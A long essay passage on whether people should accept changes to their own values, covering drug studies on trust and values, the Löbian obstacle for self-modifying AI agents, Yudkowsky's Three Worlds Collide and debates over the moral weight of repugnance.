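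Chen, Kumsta and Heinrichs (2011), in *Oxytocin and intergroup relations*, replied that the data did not clearly support the word "ethnocentrism". A later review, *Oxytocin has 'tend-and-defend' functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates*, also concludes that oxytocin makes people like their own group more without changing how they feel about outsiders. This effect is less alarming than hatred, but it is not harmless. In the dilemmas, sparing the Dutchman meant letting five other people die. If a village shared out its food on the same principle, the people at its edges would get less even though nobody disliked them. Researchers who tested oxytocin only on friends would see only an increase in affection.

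Even the original effect on trust was uncertain. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* notes that by 2015 six studies had failed to replicate it. For *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust* (2020), Declerck, Boone and colleagues, including some of the original researchers, published their analysis plan before collecting data and repeated the experiment under the same conditions. They found that oxytocin had no general effect on trust.

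Earlier research found a hint that oxytocin increases trust in men who are not very trusting to begin with. *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust* (Vogt, Bengart and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 359 such men, with the hypothesis fixed in advance. Those who received oxytocin entrusted about 15 per cent more money to a stranger. When the team added 219 men from an earlier sample, the increase was 16.9 per cent.

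Kroll and colleagues, however, found no effect in a replication with 211 people, and no sign that a person's initial level of trust made a difference. They combined their data with those of Declerck and colleagues, for a total of 532 people, and concluded that any effect was too small for most laboratories to study. Vogt and colleagues had the better design for finding an effect in distrustful men because they recruited only such men. But three of the four authors had also worked on the 2020 study that hinted at this effect, so a replication by an independent team would help.

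Twenty years of work have therefore not settled whether a nasal spray makes people more trusting, and that is only the second check on a single dose. Any increase in trust may also not be a change of values. Ernst Fehr, who worked on both the 2005 and 2026 studies, told the University of Zurich that oxytocin might strengthen the expectation that others will cooperate, which would be a change of belief, or reduce the fear of being cheated.

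### What people say they value

In most drug studies, researchers infer people's values from games and dilemmas, but in some newer ones they ask about values directly. In *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* (2026), Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues report a randomised, double-blind trial of psilocybin, the psychedelic in magic mushrooms. They gave 89 healthy adults either 25 milligrams, 10 milligrams or a placebo. PsyPost's *Psilocybin triggers lasting changes in personal values for healthy volunteers* describes the trial as evidence that the drug can have lasting effects on what people value.

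This is closer to the question than the trust game is, but most people can tell whether they have taken a strong dose of a psychedelic, and expecting to come back changed may be enough to alter someone's answers to a questionnaire. People may also describe themselves in new terms and go on behaving as before. An earlier randomised trial, *Effect of Psilocybin on Empathy and Moral Decision-Making*, found that psilocybin increased emotional empathy but did not alter moral decisions. Conversely, *Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm* found that the tranquilliser lorazepam affected what people chose in moral dilemmas but not what they judged to be right.

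Early findings in this field also tend to weaken in later studies. A small pilot study of patients with depression suggested that psilocybin made people less authoritarian. PsyPost's *New research challenges the idea that psychedelics reduce authoritarian attitudes* reports that the pilot had no randomised control group and that larger studies have since cast doubt on its result. *Effects of psychedelic use on authoritarian attitudes revisited* describes one of these, a randomised trial that compared psilocybin with escitalopram.

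At best, such experiments show that a drug changes what a group of people do or say on average, usually for a few hours. To show that it had changed a value, researchers would need to check whether the new behaviour continued when the facts changed. Suppose a woman gives more money to strangers after taking a drug. If she stops when she learns that strangers rarely repay her, the drug probably made her more optimistic. If she continues, even when nobody can see her, she may well have come to care about them. The researchers would also have to test her in many other situations, and again a year later.

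### Who could be the witness?

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill argued that the better of two pleasures is the one that nearly everyone with experience of both prefers. By this rule, a contented pig is not a competent judge of whether it would be better to be Socrates, because it knows only a pig's life.

Competent judges of a value change are hard to find. Suppose some of the people tired of feuds take a pill that suppresses the desire for revenge for a month. While it works, they judge revenge by their new values and may find it silly. Their neighbours who refuse the pill don't know what it is like to live without the desire. When the pill wears off, the volunteers will have known both conditions, but they will be judging by their old values again. A man who felt at peace during the month may then be ashamed that he let his brother's killer walk past his door.

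Mill knew that some people who have enjoyed poetry and philosophy later give them up for idleness. He did not count this as evidence against the higher pleasures, because he thought these people had lost the capacity to enjoy them. He may have been right about many of these people, but anyone in a dispute about values can give the same reply. The neighbours can say that the pill has destroyed the volunteers' sense of honour, and the volunteers can say that the neighbours have never been capable of peace.

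This difficulty matters less if the aim is only to check what the pill did. A volunteer can report what happened without deciding which condition is better or whether revenge is good. He can remember whether he thought about his enemy, slept well or lost his temper with his son, and his family can confirm much of it.

Values still affect what a witness notices. If the pill also removed his love of music, he might not mention it, because he would not miss it. The volunteers should therefore write down what they care about before they take the pill, as the Parkinson's patients did when Merner and colleagues asked which characteristics they most feared losing. Any such list will leave out things that people take for granted, so it is also worth asking relatives an open question. His wife might say that he has stopped singing, even if singing was not on his list.

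Returning volunteers would be especially helpful with the first check, whether the description matches what people want, because that question is about the old values, which the volunteers hold again. They could tell their neighbours that the pill does exactly what the scientists promised, but that life without any desire for revenge is not what they had in mind. They would be much less helpful in judging whether the new values are better, because their return to the old ones would bias their answer.

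### Trials on volunteers

A cautious species would start with a few volunteers and a change that wears off, and then try it on more people for longer. At each stage, a comparison group would take a placebo, and independent observers would look for side effects. Everyone would then return to their old values and discuss the results before the next stage began.

The return should be automatic, because letting volunteers choose whether to go back can skew the interviews. Suppose 100 people try a change and can keep it if they like it. Sixty are delighted and keep it, while 40 go back, 30 of whom disliked it. If the organisers interview only those who went back, 75 per cent of them will complain, although only 30 per cent of all the volunteers disliked the change. The organisers will hear no complaints if they interview only those who stayed.

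Small trials also miss rare disasters. If none of 300 volunteers becomes violent, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, or 80 million people in a population of eight billion. This limit comes from a common statistical rule that divides 3 by the number of people in the trial. Lowering it to one in 10,000 would take around 30,000 volunteers with no cases, and would still allow 800,000 cases in the whole population.

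Volunteers are also unlikely to be typical. People who sign up to lose the desire for revenge probably had less of it than people who don't, and citalopram's stronger effect on empathetic people suggests that a drug may work differently on those who don't volunteer. The researchers could recruit a more representative group by paying people to take part, but the payment might make them less willing to complain.

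A more serious problem is that volunteers live among people who have not changed. A hundred people without a desire for revenge may be safe if their neighbours still deter attackers. If everyone took the pill, there might be nobody left to deter them. Trials in whole villages would reveal more, but only a trial on the whole species would show what happens when no unchanged people are left. Heritable changes would be even slower to test, because the first subjects would need decades to grow up and have children. Supporters of moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs, genes or brain intervention to make people morally better, would face all these problems as well as the political ones.

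### Proving that a successor is trustworthy

A machine might avoid trials if it could prove in advance that a new version of itself would be safe. But Suber warns that a machine could read its own code without understanding itself. He also notes that no amount of rewriting would let a machine solve the halting problem, the task of working out for every possible program whether it will ever stop.

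Checking is also harder if the new version is more intelligent. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares point out that an agent cannot predict every action of a more intelligent successor without being as intelligent itself, so it needs general reasons to trust the successor. The realistic agent described by Everitt and colleagues avoids this problem because their model lets it work out what its successor would do.

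Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, using a formal system *T* that includes ordinary arithmetic. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. The agent does not know what the successor will do, but it knows that the successor will first prove each action safe in *T*. To conclude that the actions really will be safe, it has to trust *T*'s proofs. For any statement *P* about safety, it must be able to prove in *T* that

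if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, makes this disastrous. It shows that if *T* can prove the sentence "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *T* can also prove *P* itself. Suppose *T* proves that sentence, and someone adds to *T* the assumption that *P* is false. The enlarged system can then prove that *T* does not prove *P*. This amounts to proving that the enlarged system is consistent, since adding the denial of *P* causes a contradiction only if *T* proves *P*. But Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The enlarged system must therefore be inconsistent, which means that *T* proves *P*.

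If the agent can prove the sentence for every *P*, it can therefore prove every *P*, including "it is safe to burn down the laboratory", so its proofs no longer protect it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their "tiling" agents can approve successors like themselves, which can do the same in turn, like a pattern of tiles repeating across a floor.

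An agent can escape the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor must give its own successor a weaker system still. If the first agent starts with five levels of trust, the second has four and the sixth has none, so the sixth cannot approve any successor that reasons from proofs as it does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff examined several ways to stop this decline, but none was a complete solution.

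Too much trust causes a different problem. Fallenstein and Soares discuss an agent that must press a button at some point but does not care when. If it can always trust its successor to make sure the button gets pressed, it may leave the job to the successor. If every successor reasons the same way, nobody ever presses the button.

Later results have helped in part. Andrew Critch (2019) proved that a version of Löb's theorem applies even to agents that consider only proofs of limited length, so limiting proof length does not avoid the theorem. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, replaces proof with probability. It describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time, and it proves that the algorithm comes to trust its own later judgement. Roughly, if the algorithm learns that it will later give a statement a probability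 of at least 90 per cent, it gives the statement a probability of about 90 per cent or more now.

This is real progress on self-trust, but the guarantee holds only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. The guarantee also covers only the beliefs of later stages of the same process, whereas the agent wanted to trust the values of a new design. Even a complete solution would depend on how the goal was described. If the people tired of feuds had a machine that could prove all its successors would keep suppressing the desire for revenge, they might still kill each other over land.

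## Can a change be refused even if it would work exactly as intended?

People can refuse a change because they object to its purpose, and proof that it will work does not answer that objection. People tired of blood feuds would still refuse a pill that made parents indifferent to their children's murder, and better evidence that it worked would make them more certain. That choice is easy because the pill offers so little in return. A change that is repugnant in one respect and attractive in others is harder to judge.

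The best-known example of such a change comes from Yudkowsky's science-fiction novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009). He wrote it partly to illustrate points about metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true.

### The Superhappies' offer

In the story, the crew of a human starship meet two alien species near an exploding star. The first, whom they call the Babyeaters, have far more children than they can feed. A parent may have a hundred, and the adults eat nearly all of them once the children are old enough to talk and beg for their lives. A child can take a month to die. The Babyeaters love their children and regard overcoming that love as the noblest sacrifice. They have the technology to bear one child at a time but choose not to use it.

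The second species, the Superhappies, is much more advanced. They have abolished suffering among themselves, and they feel others' suffering as pain. Human life horrifies them for much the same reason that Babyeater life horrifies humans. The human commander, Akon, wonders why doctors only partly numb a child's broken finger.

The Superhappies propose that all three species change their values enough to live together, and that each receive compensation for what it gives up. Babyeater children would not become self-aware until after the age at which their parents eat them. Humans and Babyeaters would give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. To compensate the Babyeaters, humans and Superhappies would have extra infants and eat most of them shortly before they became sentient. To compensate the humans, the Superhappies would learn to want more complex pleasures, make art that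 humans enjoy and acquire a sense of humour. They would also give humans one of the Superhappies' own emotions, which they think would deepen human love.

Nobody in the crew argues that the procedure might fail, and everyone will presumably approve of it afterwards. Akon even finds the terms fair. He thinks the Superhappies would have proposed the same thing if they had been the weaker side, whereas the humans had not thought about how to compensate the Babyeaters. But the Superhappies intend to impose their terms on the Babyeaters, by force if necessary, and the crew doubt that humans are free to refuse them either.

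In one of Yudkowsky's two endings, which he called the Normal Ending, Akon accepts. The Superhappies destroy the Babyeater ship, leave to reform the Babyeaters, and arrive at Earth some weeks later. By then a quarter of Akon's crew have killed themselves, and many parents on Earth have killed their children and themselves. Akon pinches his arm to feel pain one last time, weeps, and lives happily ever after.

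In the True Ending, the ship's Confessor, an officer responsible for keeping the crew sane, stuns Akon and takes command. The crew have discovered that a ship like theirs can make a star explode. They fly back to Huygens, the human colony that connects the meeting place to Earth, give less than four hours' warning, and destroy its sun. The explosion kills fifteen billion people, including the crew, but it stops the Superhappies from reaching the rest of humanity, which stays as it was.

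The fate of the Babyeaters' children is the same in both endings, because the Superhappies can still reach them. The crew had first planned to blow up the star at the meeting place, which would have cut off the Babyeaters too. They were prepared to die for that plan until Akon reminded them that the children would then go on dying indefinitely.

### How readers divided

Yudkowsky published the story in instalments and announced that the second ending would become the true one only if a reader suggested it first. A reader did, but many readers preferred the ending in which humanity accepts. All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* describes this preference as one of the most common reactions. The wiki page is unsigned and nobody polled readers, but the comments under the story contain many examples. In the LessWrong discussion *moral truth in fiction*, one reader reported that the story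 had pushed him further towards the Superhappies.

Others would accept the terms with conditions. One wanted an assurance that losing pain would not indirectly spoil other parts of human development, and that the infants would never have been conscious. Given both, he did not think the terms were all that bad. Another suggested switching pain off by default and letting people switch it on. This would answer the Superhappies' complaint that children suffer before they are old enough to have any philosophy of suffering, and adults who valued pain could still have it.

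Some readers refused outright. One objected to having to eat his own children and lose his capacity for pain, and called the proposal an order rather than a compromise. Another thought that people care far more about their identity than about their total happiness, so Superhappy jokes and art were worth almost nothing in exchange. A different reader would turn down the change if it were offered as a gift, but could not see preferring the deaths of fifteen billion people to it.

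Yudkowsky commented that the Superhappies were "as nice as an alien species can possibly get" while remaining irrevocably opposed to human values. He said they were so nice that some of his readers agreed with them, and he wondered how that would turn out in real life. He evidently thought humans should refuse the offer, but a reader complained that he had asserted this without arguing for it.

Another reader tried to supply the argument. He thought that removing pain and negative emotions would upset the rest of the mind, and that without shame or guilt people might behave worse. The Superhappies would have to correct these effects, then the effects of the corrections, and would end up with something much more like themselves than like humans. He may be right about what would happen, but this is an objection to a change that goes wrong, and it would no longer apply if the Superhappies were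 competent enough. It doesn't settle whether humans should refuse a change that gave them exactly what the Superhappies described.

All The Tropes offers a plausible explanation of why so many readers were unmoved. People usually dread a life of pure pleasure because they imagine someone lying in bed with an electrode in his brain, without friends or curiosity. Much of the usual case against a painless life therefore does not apply to the Superhappies, who have friends, travel and make discoveries.

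Neither group's reaction is strong evidence about what humans should do. In *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?*, Yudkowsky quoted an anonymous reader who felt manipulated into agreeing, and the economist Robin Hanson, who pointed out that the choice and order of dilemmas can influence people's moral beliefs. A skilled writer with other beliefs could have made the painless humans seem pathetic, or the crew monstrous. The story is more useful as a description of a choice, to which readers can apply their own arguments.

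### The case for refusal

The argument against accepting a repugnant change can be quite short:

1. People's values concern how the world goes, and not only whether their desires are satisfied.
2. If people expect an act to make the world go worse by their values, they have a reason not to do it.
3. A species that has undergone a repugnant change will bring about things that its members now judge to be bad.
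4. Its present members therefore have a reason against the change, and the reason remains even if the change succeeds completely.

The first premise matters most, because someone who rejects it could accept almost any change. If only satisfaction counted, people could improve their lives by coming to want whatever was easiest to get. A case in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* makes this hard to believe. He imagines offering to inject someone with an addictive drug. From then on, the person will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The injections give no pleasure. The desire becomes painful only if it goes unfulfilled for an hour, which will never happen because Parfit will supply the drug free for life.

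Hardly anyone would want Parfit's injection, even though over forty years the addict would satisfy 14,600 very strong desires that he would not otherwise have had. If every satisfied desire made a life better, the injection would be a great favour to him. People want what they desire to happen, but they do not generally want extra desires just so that they can satisfy them.

The addict's deeper preferences might explain this, since he would rather not spend his life dependent on a drug. Parfit thought the theory would be more plausible if it counted only preferences about a whole life, or some large part of it. But this explanation gives up the idea that any satisfied desire is as good as another. It depends on what the person thinks of the life he is being offered, and before the injection he thinks poorly of it.

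The drug case is about what is good for one person, so it supports only part of the premise. The case of a dying woman who wants her grandchildren to be safe after she is gone supports the rest. She can spend her last day arranging a home for them, or take a pill that will make her stop caring what happens to them. Either way, she will die with no unfulfilled wish about them. She would obviously choose to arrange the home, because her wish was for their safety, not her own peace of mind.

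Parfit noted that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. A man may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if he still wants to when the time comes. If he loses interest beforehand, nothing has gone wrong by his earlier standards. Many tastes are like this, so people would have little reason to object to a change that merely replaced a liking for swimming with a liking for chess. But people who oppose cruelty want others to be safe from torture even if they themselves stop minding it.

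Eating the infants is the most disgusting of the Superhappies' terms, but whether it violates an unconditional value depends on what a person values. The infants would never have been conscious, so nobody would suffer. One reader admitted that almost nothing he valued for its own sake involved beings without consciousness. For him the third premise fails, leaving only disgust, which may not be a reliable guide. Other people think parents should not treat their offspring as food, even if the offspring cannot feel it. They have a reason to refuse, and hearing that they would later enjoy the meal would not comfort them.

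Pain is also a mixed case. Few people would insist on keeping toothache if they no longer needed its warnings, but more might want to keep grief. After the crew destroy Huygens, the ship's engineer is so distressed at having killed his home planet that a colleague suggests he have himself stunned until the explosion reaches them. He refuses because he does not think that hurting is such a crime. He seems to regard his misery as the proper response to what he has done. Humans without the capacity for such feelings would react to an atrocity without distress, and many people today would count that as a loss even if everyone still worked hard to prevent atrocities.

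The Superhappies have an answer to this. Akon tells their representative that she too must value some pain, since her people hurt when others hurt. She replies that they feel others' pain only because it was simpler to leave their empathy general. If they met a species they could not repair, they would replace the pain with a plain urge to help. That change would lose nothing she values, but it would lose something the engineer values, and the argument for refusal depends only on what the people deciding care about.

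The argument also implies that evidence that a repugnant change would work is a reason to stop, although the same evidence would be a reason to go ahead with an ordinary medicine. Suppose a change would cause a loss of 100 by present values if it worked, and do nothing if it failed. With an even chance of success, the expected loss is 50. If further trials show that the change is certain to work, the expected loss rises to 100. Reversibility would help somewhat more than verification, since a change that ended after a week would do only a week's harm, but that week would still be unacceptable.

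### What could outweigh it

The argument gives people a reason to refuse, but they usually have reasons to accept as well. The Superhappies offer much that people already value. Nearly everyone cares about relieving pain, and most people want to live in peace with their neighbours. Someone horrified by one of the terms could therefore accept the whole package without adopting anyone else's values, just as Gandhi could accept a pill he disliked in return for medicine that saved two hundred lives.

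A LessWrong contributor gave a numerical example of what species might gain by compromising. Ten civilisations each control one world, and each cares about what happens on all ten. A world run by one civilisation's values is worth 10 to that civilisation and 1 to each of the others. A world run as a compromise is worth 3 to each of them. If every civilisation follows its own values, each gets 10 from its own world and 9 from the rest, for a total of 19. If they all compromise, each gets 30.

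However, a civilisation can gain by cheating. If it follows its own values while the other nine compromise, it gets 10 + 27 = 37, and the others get 28 each. Unless the civilisations can trust or check one another, they may all end up with 19. Readers also doubted that a single policy would be worth as much as 3 to every civilisation, and it is hard to think of one for humans and Babyeaters. The example still shows that a species can do worse by its own values if it insists on them everywhere.

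This kind of compromise requires the civilisations to change only what they do. The Superhappies want to change what everyone cares about, which is a much larger demand. But changing only behaviour could leave people hating how they live. Early in the story, a member of the human crew proposes altering the Babyeaters so that they bear one child at a time, and the crew's psychologist objects that they would then loathe themselves for being unable to eat babies. A treaty that forces people to live in a way they think wicked may be crueller, and less likely to last, than a change that lets them live that way gladly.

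Repeated compromises can leave a species with few of its original values, even if each one preserves most of them. One reader wondered what would happen to the Superhappies if they kept meeting new species and changing themselves for each. If every bargain preserves 80 per cent of what remains of a species' original values, about 11 per cent will be left after ten bargains. Like Alexander's Gandhi with his pills, a species might accept each offer for good reasons and still end up with values it would never have agreed to at the start, so it would be sensible to decide beforehand how many such bargains to make.

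Those who thought refusing was not worth fifteen billion lives had a strong case, but accepting also kills people. If a quarter of humanity killed themselves, as a quarter of the crew did, more than fifteen billion people would die in any population above sixty billion. The story does not give the total human population. One might answer that the suicides come from fear of the change and that a gentler introduction could prevent many of them. The crew in the True Ending do not know that the suicides will happen, so they cannot use them to justify their decision.

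The remaining question is how bad the changed life would be by present values. Suppose each changed person's life would be worth a fraction *x* less than before, and that *N* people would undergo the change. Ignoring the suicides and future generations, refusal is better if *xN* is greater than fifteen billion. This requires *x* to be above a tenth if *N* is 150 billion, or above a thousandth if *N* is 15 trillion. The reader who would have declined the gift rejected this kind of sum because he thought a harm does not become proportionally worse as it happens to more people. But anyone who accepts the sum has to estimate how much worse the changed life would be, and readers' views seem to have ranged from much worse to better than the present one.

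### The Babyeaters' version of the argument

The case for refusal is awkward because a Babyeater could use it too. He values eating children as part of how the world should be. After a successful reform, his descendants would let their children live, which he now thinks abominable. So he has a reason to oppose the reform even if it would succeed. If the argument entitles humans to refuse the Superhappies, it seems to entitle the Babyeaters to refuse both the humans and the Superhappies.

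One of the crew suggests asking the Superhappies to alter Babyeater children so that they will never want to eat their own. Others point out that the Superhappies could treat humans the same way.

The natural reply is that the Babyeaters have unwilling victims, children who run away and plead, while humans who wish to keep their own embarrassment hurt nobody else. The Superhappies' representative has already answered this. Human children also suffer, the representative says, and they do not share the complicated theories adults use to defend pain. They only call for it to stop. An adult who refuses on behalf of the whole species is refusing for those children too.

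Being digested alive for a month is still far worse than breaking a finger, and humans already try to relieve their children's pain, while Babyeaters inflict it deliberately. Letting children grow up without pain and decide about it as adults would remove most of the remaining complaint. But these differences will not persuade a Babyeater, who knows that the children suffer and thinks the sacrifice is noble partly because it is terrible.

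A better response is to accept that the Babyeater has a reason of this kind but deny that it settles the matter for anyone else. The argument concerns what agents have reason to do, given their own values. A robber has a reason to keep his loot, but the police need not respect it. Similarly, reforming the Babyeaters can be bad by their values and good by human ones. Humans would then have a reason to support the reform, but not necessarily the right to impose it.

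This response explains why humans would want to refuse the change, but it gives a stronger species no reason to let them. Humans cannot tell the Superhappies that the argument requires them to leave humanity alone, because the Superhappies could say about humans what humans say about the Babyeaters.

The story contains a milder version of the same problem among humans. Akon's society has legalised non-consensual sex, and he finds the old prohibition quaint. The Confessor, who was born in roughly the present day, tells him that people of his generation were so appalled by the change that they nearly tried to overthrow the government. Most readers will share their horror. Under the argument for refusal, people alive now have a reason to prevent their descendants from becoming like Akon's crew. Yet in the True Ending, fifteen billion people are killed to preserve this version of humanity, and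 the crew would doubtless use the same argument against anyone who tried to restore the older values.

### Is there a standard beyond one's own values?

The Babyeater's argument has the same form as the human one, so if only one is sound, the difference must lie in the values themselves. Moral realists think it does, because they hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone values. A reader gave this sort of answer in a comment on *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, a post by the novelist Peter Watts, writing that the Babyeaters' views were simply wrong because the suffering they caused far outweighed the benefits. On this account, a Babyeater who refuses reform is making a mistake, but a human who refuses to become like him is not.

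Realism, however, makes the human case depend on whether human values are correct. If what matters is what is really bad, a change may horrify people only because their present values are mistaken. A slave-owner would find a pill that made him unable to bear slavery repugnant, since he would foresee freeing his slaves and ruining his family. A realist should still want him to take it, and she also has to consider that humans might be in his position. Parfit, who defended a form of realism in his later book *On What Matters*, held that everyone has a reason to want to avoid agony, whatever they happen to desire. If so, the Superhappies are right about at least part of their case.

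It is also hard for a realist to know which side she is on. *Three Worlds Collide assumes calibration is solved*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the Babyeaters find their duty to eat most of their children obviously correct, just as humans do their own basic moral principles. They also offer arguments they consider universal, that eating the children speeds up evolution and that every species has an interest in surviving. The crew notice that the Babyeaters could speed up evolution further by having thousands of children instead of hundreds, but have never done so, which suggests that evolution was never their real reason. The same test is worth applying to human arguments for the value of pain.

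Relativists take the opposite view, that an act is right or wrong only relative to some set of values or some agreement, so the symmetry doesn't surprise them. In his 1975 paper *Moral Relativism Defended*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman imagined a similar case, in which beings from outer space care nothing for human life. He argued that it would be odd to say that they *ought* not to harm us, since they have no reason to agree. We could still regard them as enemies and fight them.

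So humans can be relativists without having to tolerate the Babyeaters or give up their reason for refusing the Superhappies. But a relativist cannot say that either refusal is better justified than the other from a neutral position. She may also find it hard to say why people should trust their present values over the ones they would have after the change. People would approve of whichever values they held, and by her account there is no independent standard for choosing between them. She can say at most that people have to decide with the values they have.

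Yudkowsky's view lies between these two. He thinks that when humans call something right, the word refers to a fixed standard, roughly the one that human values pick out. The Babyeaters' word refers to a different standard. In the story, the Confessor tells Akon that the aliens "are not asking the same question we are", even if a translator uses the same word for both. The Babyeaters are correct about what is baby-eating, and humans, when they reason well, are correct about what is right. The two species therefore don't disagree, though they may still have many reasons to fight.

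Because the standard is fixed, changing people's values would not change what is right. If everyone took a pill that made them approve of murder, they would use the word "right" for something else, and murder would be as wrong as before. Likewise, if people began to say "eight" when they meant seven, there would still be seven days in a week. This firmly supports the case for refusal, because neither the changed humans' approval of what they did nor their satisfaction in it would justify it.

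This support is firmer for humans than for anyone who has to deal with them. A Babyeater can fix the meaning of his own word in the same way and conclude that no reform could make it *baby-eating* to spare a child. The two sides are still symmetrical, but in how their languages work rather than in their claims to be right. On Yudkowsky's account, humans can truthfully say that only their standard is about rightness, but this gives the Babyeater nothing he cares about.

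It is also unclear what exactly the word is fixed to. One reader was struck that people as similar as the story's audience could have totally different intuitions about which ending was better. If the standard depends on what those readers value, there may be no single verdict on the offer. The Confessor's generation and Akon's are both human too, and they differ even more than those readers do.

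One way to deal with such disagreements is to ask what people would value if they knew more and had thought longer. Yudkowsky has proposed something like this for humanity as a whole, called "coherent extrapolated volition", so it can be combined with his view of what "right" means, but it also appeals to people who do not share that view. Present horror then counts only provisionally, because reflection might change it. Humans might decide that eating an infant without a mind is no worse than eating an egg, or their objection might grow clearer and stronger.

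The reflection has to begin from present values and take place before the change. Asking the altered humans what they think on reflection would be no better than asking anyone else whose values were changed in a way that made them approve of the change. Reflection may also take a long time. During the crisis, Akon realises that he has always accepted his society's view of pain without thinking it through, but the Superhappies want an answer at once because Babyeater children are dying while he thinks.

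Reflection may not remove the conflict with the Babyeaters. The crew's psychologist doubts that any argument could persuade them to stop eating babies. She fears that if one did, they would exterminate themselves as punishment, because they have no concept of forgiveness. If Babyeaters and humans would still disagree after unlimited thought, each species could appeal equally well to its own reflective values. An appeal to reflection is more useful for deciding what humans should do about their own doubts than for settling disputes between species.

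These positions all allow that humans could have a reason to refuse the Superhappies' offer even if the change would work perfectly. They differ about what would show that the reason was a bad one. For a realist, it would be the discovery that human values are false. On the reflective view, it would be evidence that humans would drop the objection if they thought about it properly. A relativist would look for a conflict with something humans value more. None of them would accept the changed humans' contentment as enough to show that the reason was bad.

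### A reason or a bar?

If a species should always refuse a change that is repugnant by its present values, then the Babyeaters should go on eating their children forever and the slave-owner should refuse his pill. Almost nobody outside those societies would accept either conclusion. The rule would also forbid bargains that a species would favour by its own values, such as enduring one minor but disgusting alteration to prevent a war.

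The more defensible conclusion is that repugnance is one reason among others, though it can be a very strong one. Its strength depends on how bad the intended result would be, whether the offended value is conditional, like a wish to swim, and how much of the benefit people could get another way. The Superhappies' terms can be judged separately. A species could reasonably welcome an end to toothache, hesitate over the loss of grief, and refuse to eat its infants unless the alternative was a catastrophe.

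Some people will still have reasons that rule out a change whatever its benefits. The Gandhi who cares only about never killing anyone himself is one example. If a people hold that they must never become the kind of parents who could harm a child, no amount of pleasure or peace will persuade them to accept a change that would make them so. The bar comes from the content of their value, and it binds only those who hold it. They would also need to be sure that it is a value of theirs and not merely instinctive revulsion.

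## Is repugnance a reason or a bias?

People use the word "repugnance" for both a feeling of revulsion and a judgment that something is abhorrent, although either can occur without the other. A medical student may feel sick at her first dissection and still approve of dissection, and a judge may find a fraud against elderly widows abhorrent without feeling any nausea. The case for refusing a repugnant change depends on the judgment that the intended result would be terrible by the values people hold now. Revulsion might be a sign that such a judgment is correct, or it might only be a reaction to something strange.

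It can be hard to tell whether repugnance is a reason or a bias. Someone who shudders at the thought of eating an infant that never had a mind may be responding to a value she holds about parents and children, or she may be feeling the same disgust she would feel at a plate of insects.

### Kass and the shudder

The best-known defence of repugnance comes from the bioethicist Leon Kass, who was writing about human cloning. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, a law journal article expanded from a 1997 magazine piece, Kass (1998) conceded that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. But he claimed that in crucial cases repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it."

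Kass cites as evidence other acts that horrify people, including incest between a father and his consenting adult daughter, sex with animals, mutilating a corpse and eating human flesh. He doubts that any argument can fully account for the horror of these acts, and he thinks it would be absurd to distrust the horror for that reason. If someone said that incest is wrong only because inbreeding carries genetic risks, most people would feel that this missed the point. He concludes that widespread revulsion is prima facie evidence that something is wrong, and that people who want to dismiss it as timidity or superstition must make the case.

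Kass is right that people can know something is wrong before they can explain why. But his examples include rape and murder, and there are excellent arguments against both. Those arguments do not make a reader feel the horror of a murder, but they can be complete without doing so. The dispute is about the other cases, where the horror remains and the arguments seem thin. Kass cannot assume that horror is a reliable guide in those cases just because it is reliable about murder.

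Kass also says that cloning repels people because it violates things they rightly hold dear, not because it is new. This is hard to check while cloning is still new. He mentions in vitro fertilisation as a practice people have got used to, and regards this as a kind of softening. But people may instead have learned something from meeting the children and seeing that their parents loved them. If revulsion fades because people have found that what they feared did not happen, that is evidence against it, but if it fades only because they have seen the practice often, that shows very little.

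### Disgusts that people have given up

Many white Americans once found marriage between black and white people revolting, and some states banned it until the Supreme Court struck down their laws in 1967. Kass's opponents cite such cases to show that strong, widely shared disgust can be worthless as moral evidence. The Knowledge Problem blog post *Repugnance, Outrage, and Other Moral Excuses* puts interracial marriage on a long list with vaccination, dissection, religious toleration, caesarean sections and male nurses, and concludes that repugnance is "habitually unreliable."

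A list of disgusts that people have abandoned cannot show how often disgust is wrong, because it leaves out the ones they have kept, such as disgust at cannibalism. Moral progress has also given people new revulsions. Crowds once enjoyed public executions, which many of their descendants would be unable to watch. But the list does show that the feeling alone does not distinguish mistaken disgust from justified disgust, since opponents of interracial marriage were presumably as sure of their disgust as anyone is of their disgust at incest.

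In *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum offers a way to tell whether repugnance is a reason or a bias. She discusses Kass along with other defenders of disgust, such as William Miller, who measured a society's degree of civilisation by the barriers it has put between itself and the disgusting. Nussbaum thinks disgust contains both a sensation and the thought that contact with the thing would contaminate us. In an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin, people sniffed the same smell of decay but reacted very differently depending on whether they believed it came from cheese or from faeces. According to Benatar's review of the book, Nussbaum considers the thought of contamination typically unreasonable and full of "magical ideas of contamination."

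Disgust may do little harm when its object is a corpse. *Two kinds of disgust*, a passage from one of Martha Nussbaum's later books reprinted in First Things, contrasts disgust at such "primary objects" with projective disgust, in which people treat a group of human beings as if they were contaminating too. In *Discussing Disgust*, an interview with Julian Sanchez in Reason, she gives anti-Semitism and misogyny as examples. She also compares disgust with anger. If someone has murdered her child, she can give other people reasons to be angry, and they will share her outrage if they accept those reasons, but a man who finds gay people disgusting has no comparable reasons to offer.

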